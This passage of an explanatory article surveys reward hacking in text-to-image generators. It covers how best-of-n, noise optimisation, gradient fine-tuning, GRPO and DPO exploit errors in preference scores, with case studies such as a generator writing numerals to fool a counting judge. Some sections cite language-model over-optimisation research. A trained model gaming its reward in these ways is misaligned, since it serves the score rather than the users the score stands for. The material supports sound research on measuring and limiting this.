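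Researchers have yet to test whether people who request a blurred, angry or ugly picture would prefer it to a more attractive one that ignores the request. They could ask such users to choose between the two. If most chose the attractive picture, HPSv3 would be predicting their behaviour correctly, and the complaint would be about users' inconsistency. If most chose what they had asked for, HPSv3 would be misjudging the users it is supposed to represent, however well it matched the raters whose judgements it was trained on.

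## How does optimising a score come to exploit its errors?

When HPSv3 overrates a polished picture, the error does little harm until a developer uses the score to choose or change images. The harm then depends on how hard the method searches for high scores and how far it can depart from the generator's usual output. Choosing among finished images stays closest to that output. Adjusting the starting noise can produce pictures that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, and training changes the generator for every later prompt. This ranking is rough, because a long search over noise can raise a score more than a short training run.

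### Choosing among finished images

Best-of-n does not change the generator, so the selected image is always one that the generator could have made in a single attempt. The method can make a rare kind of image at most n times as common. If one output in 1,000 has a certain flaw, at most 6.4% of best-of-64 selections will have it.

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured how much choosing the best of several images helps Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it. A single image was correct for 41.2% of prompts. Choosing the best of 16 with PickScore raised this to 46.5%, and choosing with a vision-language judge raised it to 58.8%. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so both methods often missed a correct image. The test covered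 only whether images matched their prompts, so it probably understates how much PickScore improves their looks.

### Adjusting the starting noise

ReNO, the method behind the experiments on faces and occupations, also keeps the generator fixed. Instead of drawing more noise at random, it calculates how each value in the noise affects the score, and changes all the values slightly in the direction that raises it:

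new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of [K(ε) + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …]

Here ε is the noise, each R is a score for the current image, and each λ is a weight. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) combines HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP. It uses generators that make an image in one step, because gradients can explode or vanish when passed back through many steps. Each image takes 20 to 50 seconds, with up to 50 updates.

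The term K(ε) keeps the noise close to the kind that the generator normally receives. For noise made of m values,

K(ε) = (m − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

where ‖ε‖ is the length of the noise, the square root of the sum of its squared values. K is highest when this length is √(m − 1), or about 128 for 16,384 values. Eyring and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated generator with fixed weights should not produce hacked images from noise that stays near its normal distribution. They also limit the number of updates, and say that reaching the true maximum would be undesirable.

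However, K depends only on the length of the noise, and noise of the right length can still have a pattern that random sampling would almost never produce. In the earlier experiments, which raised one score at a time without the protection of combining several, ReNO made faces attractive when the prompt asked for unattractive ones, and changed the apparent race of doctors. These results show that keeping the generator fixed does not by itself prevent exploitation.

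### The objective behind training

In Bhatnagar's measurements, a best-of-16 search took 28.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one image from a trained generator. At those speeds, the trained generator would need about 134,000 prompts to save as much GPU time as each 1,000 GPU-hours of training used.

The usual training objective, as Su and colleagues give it, is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ original generator)

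The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new generator's probability of making an image and the original's, averaged over the new generator's images. If the new generator were ten times as likely as the original to make each of its images, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) gives in an equivalent form:

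p_new(x) = p_original(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of making image x, r(x) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The two portraits in the first section differed by 0.49 in PickScore. If a generator could make both from the same prompt, training would ideally multiply the odds of the first over the second by 2.7 with β = 0.5, and by 134 with β = 0.1. The increase is the same whether the 0.49 comes from a better picture or from an error in the score.

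As β approaches zero, the ideal generator makes only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this loss of variety "reward hacking". Variety would be lost even with a perfect score, so this is a separate problem from exploiting the score's errors.

For a generator that works in many steps, the KL divergence has no simple formula. The same paper replaces it with an upper bound based on the squared difference between the two generators' noise predictions at each step. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward, so the same β can set a stricter limit in one paper than in another.

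*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows the effect of changing the penalty weight β for a network that learns to adjust the starting noise. ImageReward rose by 0.19 without a penalty, by 0.25 with β = 0.01, by 0.14 with β = 0.1, and hardly at all with β = 1. The difference between β = 0.01 and no penalty is within the reported spread of about 0.1 on each figure. The network was trained to raise ImageReward, so these gains don't show that people would like the images better.

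### Passing the score's gradient into the generator

A preference model is a neural network, so a developer can calculate how a small change to any pixel in an image would affect the score. The developer can then continue the calculation back through the generator to find how to change its weights to raise the score.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues developed with ImageReward, trains the generator using reward gradients from late in sampling. They predicted the final image at each of 40 sampling steps and scored the predictions. Before step 15 all the predictions scored poorly, but after step 30 the scores generally separated good results from bad. ReFL therefore runs the generator without tracking gradients up to a random step between 30 and 40. It then tracks gradients for the next step, predicts the finished image from there, scores it and sends the gradient back through that one step. Between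 these updates, the generator trains on ordinary pairs of images and captions, which slows overfitting to the reward.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which runs the whole sampling process and scores the finished image. Sending the gradient back through every step takes a lot of memory. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that DRaFT reduces this by training a small set of added weights and recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. A variant, DRaFT-K, sends the gradient through only the last K steps.

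Results conflict on training with the last step alone. Xu and colleagues found that it was very unstable and worked badly. According to *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), cutting DRaFT to a single step made it learn much more from each sample. A variant that reduces the noise in this one-step gradient trained about twice as fast as ReFL. It is unclear which difference between the methods explains the conflict.

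### Reinforcement learning from sampled images

Reinforcement learning needs only each image's score, not the score's gradient, so the reward can also be a count of correct objects or a yes/no answer from a judge. The generator makes some images, and training then raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring ones. This requires calculating each step's probability, which is easy in DDPO because it treats every denoising step as a draw from a bell curve (*Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, 2026).

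Many recent generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise fully determines the image. Flow-GRPO adds a little fresh noise at each generation step and corrects the step so that the overall distribution of images should stay the same. It can then use GRPO, which compares images within a group. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the update as follows.

Suppose four images for one prompt have PickScores of 20.1, 20.3, 20.5 and 21.1. Their mean is 20.5 and their standard deviation is 0.37. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each image an advantage A, here −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. For a given sampling step, let q be the new probability of that step divided by the old one. Each image then contributes

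min(q × A, clip(q) × A)

where clip(q) keeps q within a fixed range, say 0.8 to 1.2. If an update gives the four images ratios of 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 and 1.10, their contributions are −0.96, −0.51, 0 and +1.76. The average is 0.074, compared with zero before the update. With a KL divergence of 0.2 and β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.008, so the objective has risen by 0.066.

Clipping removes any benefit from raising the best image's ratio above 1.2 or lowering the worst image's below 0.8. This limits each update, but thousands of small updates in the same direction can still change the generator a lot. The best image in the example would get the same +1.60 even if its lead came only from stronger colours that PickScore overrates.

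DiffusionNFT also learns from the scores of sampled images, but Bhatnagar notes that it does so on the forward process, which adds noise to finished images. It therefore doesn't need a probability for each sampling step.

Training can make a generator often produce images that best-of-n would rarely find. In Bhatnagar's study, a generator trained with Flow-GRPO solved 20 prompts that the original had failed in 128 attempts each. Given 1,024 attempts, the original solved only ten of them. The reward was GenEval, which checks whether an image matches its prompt, and the rare images were improvements. If the reward were a preference score, training could just as well make the generator often produce images that were once rare and score well only because of a scoring error.

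### Training on pairs without a separate score

Diffusion-DPO skips the preference model and trains the generator directly on pairs that people have voted on. It relies on the exact solution above. Rearranging that formula expresses the reward through the two generators:

r(x) = β log(p_new(x)/p_original(x)) + β log Z

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each vote. Z cancels because both images in a pair share a prompt and so have the same Z. Training then raises the probability of the votes people cast.

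Image probabilities are hard to calculate, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors in their place. It adds noise to both images and measures how well each generator predicts that noise. A lower error roughly means that the generator is more likely to make the image. The loss is

−log σ(k × [(drop in error on the chosen image) − (drop in error on the rejected image)])

where σ turns a number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, k is a constant that includes β, and each drop compares the new generator with the original. Suppose the error on the chosen image falls from 0.50 to 0.48, and the error on the rejected image rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The difference is 0.03. With k = 50, the predicted probability of the vote is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20, down from 0.69 at the start.

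The loss would be the same if the error rose by 0.01 on the chosen image and by 0.04 on the rejected one. The generator would then be worse at both images, and only the gap between their errors would have improved.

A generator trained directly on people's votes, without a separate score, has no scoring network whose errors it can exploit during training. It can still learn the biases in the votes and extend them beyond the images that people compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in language models trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons in place of human judgement. The less capable models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer.

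### Why selection picks out errors

All these methods make high scores more common, and a high score is partly luck. Write the score of an image as

S = Q + E

where Q is its true quality and E is the error. Suppose that Q and E vary independently across a generator's images, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. S then has variance 2. The highest of 64 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.34, so the best of 64 images has an average score of 2.34 × √2, or about 3.3.

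On average, its true quality is only half of that, about 1.7, because quality accounts for half the variance in the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

expected quality = score × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The error averaged zero before selection but averages 1.7 in the selected images. Selection still helped, since a random image has a quality of 0, but selecting with a perfect score would have given an image with a quality of 2.3.

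In this example the score picks the better of two random images 75% of the time. If the error variance were four times as large, accuracy would be 65% and the best of 64 images would have a quality of about 1.0. At 56% accuracy, the earlier estimate for a preference model comparing images from the same generator, quality would be about 0.4. Low accuracy reduces the benefit of selection, but if the errors are independent and normal, selecting from more images never makes the chosen images worse.

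As the generator's images become equally good during training, the share of the variance in their scores that comes from quality can also fall. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which then magnifies the remaining errors. Wang and colleagues blame this effect for reward hacking and use pairwise comparisons instead of raw scores.

Bhatnagar's human labels suggest that selecting images by score can favour those the scorer misjudges. One vision-language model chose the best of 16 images, and a different one judged the results. The judge passed 34.7% of the selected images that people had marked as incorrect, but only 18.8% of the incorrect images from the Flow-GRPO generator. The first model had probably chosen images with mistakes that both models tend to miss. The comparison is imperfect because the images came from two versions of the generator, which may make different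 mistakes.

### What makes quality fall

Quality can fall as the score rises only if the score's errors depend on the image. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the error were the same for every image, best-of-n would still pick the same images.

Large errors in a few unusual images can make the actual quality of the chosen images fall. Suppose that 1% of a generator's images have an odd texture that adds 10 to the score. The table shows the average results of best-of-n with normal errors only, with the texture as well, and with a texture that also makes the image 2 points worse.

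| Images generated | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Quality, with harmless texture | Quality, with harmful texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −1.3 |

With 16 images, the texture is usually absent and selection works almost normally. With 256, at least one image has the texture 92% of the time, and an image with it is then nearly always selected. If the texture is harmless, the quality of the selected image falls towards that of a random image, but not below it. Quality rises again with about 1,000 images, because several then have the texture and their real quality affects which one is selected. If the texture is harmful, best-of-256 gives a much worse image than taking the first one.

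This flaw would lower pairwise accuracy on a standard test only slightly, from 75% to 74%, because just 2% or so of random pairs contain exactly one image with the texture. Two preference models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore behave very differently when a developer optimises against them.

Quality can also fall because a feature that people like in moderation becomes harmful in excess. Suppose quality depends on contrast z as z − z²/4, and the score is z. If voters compared only images with contrast between −1 and 1, the score would match their preference on every pair. Quality peaks at z = 2, returns to zero at z = 4 and falls to −3 at z = 6, while the score keeps rising.

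If contrast in a generator's images follows a standard normal distribution, only about one image in 31,600 has a contrast above 4, and the highest-scoring of 64 images typically has a contrast of 2.3, just past the peak at 2. Training, however, can shift the average contrast of all the images, and this score doesn't fall when contrast passes 2.

*GARDO* (2025) formally defines a reward as hackable if some generator that maximises it has lower true quality, on average, than the original generator. The contrast score meets this definition, although a developer who stopped training early would get better images from it. A hackable score can therefore still be useful, but the developer needs other evidence to decide when to stop.

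### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality rises and falls as a language model is optimised against a preference model. Human votes would have cost too much, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller preference models on its labels, optimised a language model against each one, and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

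They plotted this quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n, the divergence comes directly from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, the KL divergence is 3.17, so its square root, d, is 1.78. One formula fitted the best-of-n results and another fitted the reinforcement learning results. Both formulas use fitted constants α and β, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Each curve's peak is found by setting its slope to zero.

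| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True quality, relative to the start | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Quality at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or about 147 samples. Reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5 would peak at d = 2.72.

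The α term describes the steady gain from selecting on an imperfect score. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to outputs unlike those in the preference model's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. β fell smoothly as they made the preference model larger. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

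Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. The study of DPO found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted its results well, but a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons used to train the preference model. A developer would need such a law to decide how many more comparisons to buy.

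No published study appears to have fitted either formula to an image generator. Bhatnagar's best-of-n results come closest and show no reversal. With the vision-language picker, the share of correct images rose from 58.8% with 16 attempts to 60.3% with 32. But 32 attempts correspond to a d of only 1.58, which may be too small to reach a peak. The study also measured correctness, not overall quality.

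Other experiments with image generators cover greater distances or more methods, but would not settle the question either. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) trained generators with ImageReward at three strengths of KL penalty, and tracked brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. Extreme values of these measures can be a sign of exploitation, but they do not show where human-judged quality peaks. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compared best-of-n, supervised training and reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion 2.1. For each trained generator, it chose the earliest checkpoint at which the most images had a higher reward than the original generator's, and one checkpoint per reward is too few to trace a curve.

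Best-of-n would be the easiest way to test the formulas on images, because its KL divergence is known exactly. Researchers could generate 1,000 images for each of several hundred prompts, use PickScore to select the highest-scoring image from groups of increasing size, and have people compare each selected image with a random one. For trained generators, they would also have to estimate the divergence, and errors in the estimate could change the shape of the curve.

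### Are gradient methods easier to exploit?

Writers on image generators often associate reward hacking with gradient methods. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, names DRaFT and the similar AlignProp when discussing the problem. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning gets one number for each image, whereas the gradient shows how each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image affects the score. If the score rises steeply with some faint pattern, following the gradient will add that pattern to the image, but random sampling may never produce it. *NormGuard* (2026) describes an earlier method, RSA-FT, whose developers attributed reward hacking to such steep regions and tried to flatten them.

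Scores can diverge quickly under gradient training. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to raise its CLIP score alone. After 200 steps the CLIP score was up 3.4%, and two preference scores, HPS and the team's own HP, had barely moved. After 400 steps the CLIP score was up 7.3%, HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%. No people judged these images, and CLIP measures only how well an image matches its prompt, so some of the divergence may be a real trade-off between matching the prompt and looking good.

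The team blames hacking partly on a loss that sets the same target for every prompt, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. But the loss as written subtracts the reward from a constant target, and a constant has no effect on the gradient. Their more convincing point is that the loss keeps pushing the score up after it has reached the highest value that good images for a prompt can get. Reinforcement learning does this too, and it has also produced hacked images. *GARDO* reports that Flow-GRPO lost image quality when its reward was a check of the text written in the picture.

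Speed could explain much of the difference in reputation. The 2025 survey reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning did. If both methods lose quality at the same score, the faster one will look more fragile after the same number of steps. Papers also disagree on which is more stable. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes methods like DDPO as unstable, especially at large scale, while *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* calls gradient methods unstable because their gradients are noisy.

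Gradient training and reinforcement learning may also exploit different errors. The gradient methods ReFL and DRaFT-K work through the last steps of sampling, which mostly settle texture and fine detail. Bhatnagar tested which steps produced the gains from Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using 33 prompts on which training had helped a lot. When the trained generator ran only the first 8 of 40 steps and the original generator finished the image, 89% of the gain remained. When the original ran the first 8 steps and the trained generator finished, 30% remained. Gradient training might therefore lead more often to harsh textures, and reinforcement learning to changes in layout. However, that study rewarded correct objects and positions, which generators settle early. A preference score might have more effect on later steps.

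Results from language models show why it is difficult to compare optimisation methods fairly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods looked very different when compared at equal KL divergence. They looked much more alike when compared on true quality at the same preference score.

Researchers could train copies of one image generator against the same preference score, some with DRaFT, which uses the score's gradient, and some with Flow-GRPO, which doesn't. They would save each copy when its score had risen by set amounts, then have people compare images from copies with equal gains, without telling them which method was used. If people liked the DRaFT images less, that would suggest gradient methods exploit the score's errors more. If they liked both equally, gradient methods would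 only be faster, and a developer could get the same quality by stopping sooner.

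## What do generators do when they are trained to raise a score?

One generator, trained to show the right number of animals, learned to write the number in the picture instead. Another, trained to raise HPSv3, added a person to a scene when the prompt mentioned only a hat and a snowball. Researchers found most failures of this kind by looking at images after training. This shows that a failure can happen, but not how common it is or whether people would have preferred the pictures the generator made before this training.

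### Early cases

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards, two of which were based on JPEG file size rather than taste. The generator learned to remove backgrounds and smooth whatever was left when small files were rewarded, and to add fine noise and sharp edges when large files were rewarded.

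To train for aesthetic quality, the reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor's score, and each prompt named one of 45 common animals. Training turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings. AIhub's *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes minimalist black-and-white line drawings and takes them as a sign of what the predictor favours. This is plausible, because the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork. However, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports that the original aesthetic results came from a buggy implementation, so the bug may partly explain the line drawings. The drawings also didn't violate the prompts, which named an animal but no style.

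A counting task gave a much clearer case of hacking, because anyone can count the animals in an image and recognise the failure without a vote. The prompts had the form "n animals". LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. According to the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, the generator learned to fool LLaVA by producing text that loosely resembled the right number.

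The same kind of reward also led to real improvements. After training, images of animals doing human activities matched their prompts much better, including some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", that had never succeeded before. Nearly all of these images also became more cartoon-like, although style was not explicitly part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of such animals in the generator's original training data may mostly have been cartoons, or that simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognise. Only the second explanation would mean that training had exploited the reward.

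With every objective, further training eventually destroyed any meaningful content in the images, according to the project page. The paper left this over-optimisation to future work.

The DRaFT paper tested its gradient method with the same 45 animals and the same aesthetic predictor. The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. The paper calls this reward hacking and attributes it to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* disputes this with a proof that the collapse does not depend on flaws in the reward. DRaFT's developers had tried randomly switching off parts of the scoring network. On this view, that cannot help because it only creates a new reward to maximise.

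The proof applies to a generator that can change without restriction until it reaches the maximum score. Real training runs stop earlier, so the quality of the score can still matter. If many different pictures score almost equally, narrowing the output to one of them raises the score very little. If one kind of picture scores much higher than the rest, training will reduce variety much sooner.

In other DRaFT runs, training with HPSv2 generally made pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. A larger run combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. The trained generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original followed less than half the time, but it also produced detailed images for some prompts that asked for a simpler style.

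### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, made a more systematic comparison. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, with four different rewards:

- HPSv2, which they call HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds the requested objects
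- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, with eight scores tracked throughout. Most of the improvement was in scores similar to the reward. When HPS was the reward, HPS and the aesthetic predictor rose, while the object detector's score and ORM fell. Training with the detector or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA, a measure of image quality. The combined reward gave smaller and steadier gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any of the runs.

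The plots for the HPS run stop at 1,200 steps because the values began to collapse soon afterwards. If HPS itself collapsed, the training had probably become unstable, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

The faults in the images depended on the reward. HPS training led to vivid backgrounds and unrealistic, saturated colours, and adding the object detector did not prevent this. Training with the detector or ORM led to simpler scenes built around the requested objects, probably because an interesting background adds little or nothing to these rewards.

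Malformed objects appeared in images after training with each of the four rewards. Examples included tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, duplicated limbs and outlines, and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call these malformations a universal failure of the rewards. But the generator may have produced malformed objects before training, and the rewards may only have failed to remove them, so the important comparison is with the generator before training.

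### Malformed images that score well

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test whether the scores penalise malformed objects. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, and people had judged one sound and the other malformed. HPS gave the sound image the higher score 53% of the time, and the aesthetic predictor did so 42%. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

| Score | Sound image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Correct when the scores differ (%) |
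|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 41.6 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53.5 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68.2 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 73.6 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 78.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 78.2 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80.5 |

With 202 pairs, HPS's result is consistent with guessing. The aesthetic predictor's result is further below 50% than chance would easily explain, so it tended to give the malformed image in these pairs the higher score.

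The object detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score, but when either scored one image higher, it was right about three times in four. In GRPO, a tie does not push the generator towards either image, so malformed objects can persist, and training on the aesthetic predictor's score could make them more common.

For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the sound image 0.227 and the malformed one 0.290, while the object detector gave both 0.9. If many of the malformed images in this test came from generators trained with HPS, they would already have had high HPS scores, and the test would understate how well HPS detects malformed objects in ordinary images.

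### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the best scorer in that test, to penalise malformed images. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, without changing its weights. The model answers whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the reward is

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the model's probabilities for the two answers. With probabilities of 0.2 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no", the reward would be 0.75.

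The team improved the question automatically, using about 200 labelled samples. In each round, a language model examined mistakes, suggested how the question had caused them and rewrote it. The procedure kept the versions that best separated well-formed images from malformed ones. The first question asked about artefacts that did not look realistic. A later version listed irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

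The 80% accuracy may be too high, because the paper gives similar sizes for the collection used to improve the question and the one used to test it, so the two may overlap. The question also leaves out the user's prompt, so the model has to guess from the picture whether a strange shape was deliberate. For example, a bear's head on a human body is a mistake if the user asked for a tennis player, but may be right if they asked for a folk tale illustration.

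Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier rewards and trained again. They evaluated the results with WISE, the benchmark of world knowledge, using GPT-4o to rate the images. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives the same measurements for a larger version of Janus-Pro. In the table, 1B and 7B mean about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

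| Generator and reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B, before training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

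ArtifactReward raised the realism rating for both sizes, and when Hong and colleagues combined it with each of the other rewards. Combined with HPS, it lowered the aesthetic rating, which they attribute to less exaggerated colour. The realism gain is better evidence than a higher ArtifactReward score would be, because a different model rated the images. But GPT-4o and Qwen may miss some of the same mistakes, and nobody asked people to compare the images.

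A higher realism rating also does not always mean a better image. If the prompt asks for a loose watercolour, a reward that favours realistic images could make the picture look more like a photograph. The instruction to disregard deliberate styles should reduce this risk, but these ratings do not show whether it does.

### Did the pictures get worse?

The results for the 1B generator complicate the claim that HPS training harmed quality. Its realism rating rose from 0.355 to 0.452 with HPS alone, and its rating for matching the prompt also rose, even though its object detector and ORM scores fell during training. By Hong and colleagues' definition, reward hacking makes results worse on the true objective. If the WISE ratings measure that objective, HPS training improved the 1B generator.

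The 7B generator fits the claim better. HPS training raised its aesthetic rating but lowered its realism, prompt-match and overall ratings. The two generators differed in a similar way on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned models as judges. The benchmark's perception rating, which covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, rose from 0.406 to 0.424 for the smaller generator and fell slightly, from 0.439 to 0.436, for the larger one.

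One explanation is that the smaller generator started with so many obvious faults that even a crude score could help it, while the larger one had fewer, so HPS's errors had more influence on the result. This would match the over-optimisation curves in the previous section. But two generators are too few to establish the pattern, and they may have responded differently to the same training settings.

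Using GPT-4o as the judge is another reason for caution, because vision-language models are poor at spotting impossible anatomy. It could have given the smaller generator credit for brighter, cleaner pictures while missing their malformed limbs. The pictures could equally have improved overall, despite their saturated colours. Having people vote between images made before and after training would help to settle this.

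There is also little evidence that training made malformed objects more common. None of the original rewards meaningfully raised ArtifactReward's score during training, so they did not fix the problem. But on EvalAlign, a benchmark that measures how plausible an image's content is, HPS training lowered the smaller generator's score only from 0.764 to 0.757, and the larger one's from 0.869 to 0.854. These results suggest that the generators already produced many of the malformed objects before training.

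### When scores disagree after optimisation

In an experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *AutoRubric-T2I* compared training on preference scores with training on written rules. One prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training with HPSv3, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. The example is easy to judge by eye, but it is only one image, chosen to illustrate the problem.

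A developer could report that HPSv3 training helped or harmed prompt faithfulness, depending on which benchmark they used. The training lowered the overall result on UniGenBench++, which tests whether images match their prompts, from 61.0 to 58.8 with short prompts and from 64.0 to 62.6 with long ones. On TIIF, which also tests how well images follow instructions, it raised the result from 65.3 to 68.8 with short prompts and from 62.7 to 64.3 with long ones.

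Style scores fell more consistently on UniGenBench++ than on TIIF. On UniGenBench++, HPSv3 training lowered the style score from 87.6 to 81.2 with short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 with long ones, and PickScore training lowered it to 84.8 and 86.7, respectively. On TIIF, HPSv3 training raised the style score by 6.7 points with short prompts and lowered it by 6.6 with long ones. Each of these TIIF changes may come from just two images, because nearly all of TIIF's style scores are multiples of about 3.3 points, as they would be with 30 prompts.

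The project also asked 30 annotators to choose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They chose the image from the generator trained with the written rules 44.8% of the time. This is evidence that people liked those images, but it does not show whether training with HPSv3 made the generator's images worse.

Scores can also disagree after much weaker optimisation. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, left the generator unchanged and chose its starting noise. They trained small networks to predict an image's score using only the prompt and the noise. For each prompt, a network predicted scores for 100 random noises, and the generator made an image from the highest-scoring one.

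Kim and Mills tested three such networks, trained to predict HPSv2 scores, with the generator SDXL on 100 prompts. Depending on the network, the new image had a higher HPSv2 score than an ordinary one for 52 to 58 prompts, but a higher ImageReward score for only 39 to 43. HPSv2, HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward all rose for only 12 to 16 prompts.

With the most successful network, the HPSv2 score rose for 58 of 100 prompts. The ImageReward score also rose for 30 of those 58, and for 13 of the other 42. A gain on ImageReward was therefore more likely when HPSv2 rose, but it still occurred only about half the time.

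These results are weak evidence of hacking. Choosing the noise hardly raised the HPSv2 score itself, and with only 100 prompts, each count could be off by about ten in either direction. On a larger set of 3,200 prompts, the same kind of network slightly lowered SDXL's average ImageReward score but raised the average for three other generators.

Kim and Mills conclude that HPSv2 and PickScore are better training targets than ImageReward, because gains on them carry over to other scores more often. But scores can also rise together because they share errors. HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP, while ImageReward is not. In the Janus-Pro experiment, HPS and the aesthetic predictor, which also uses CLIP, rose together while the colours became unrealistic.

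The score that disagrees with the others can also be the one that is wrong. For the prompt "Four dogs on the street", two of the networks led to images with four dogs, and HPSv2 and HPSv3 scored these highest. ImageReward ranked one of them below the ordinary image, and PickScore gave its highest score to an image with only three dogs. When scores disagree after optimisation, at least one of them is wrong, but a developer needs people or a prompt with a checkable answer to find out which.

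### Six kinds of failure

The failures fall into six groups, and the evidence for them varies.

| Failure | Example | What established it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and contrast | Saturated colours after HPS training | Researchers' inspection |
| Added decoration | Extra detail in a simple style, or a person beside a hat and snowball | Researchers' inspection |
| Malformed structure | Bent rackets and doubled limbs | People identified malformed images, but only inspection linked them to training |
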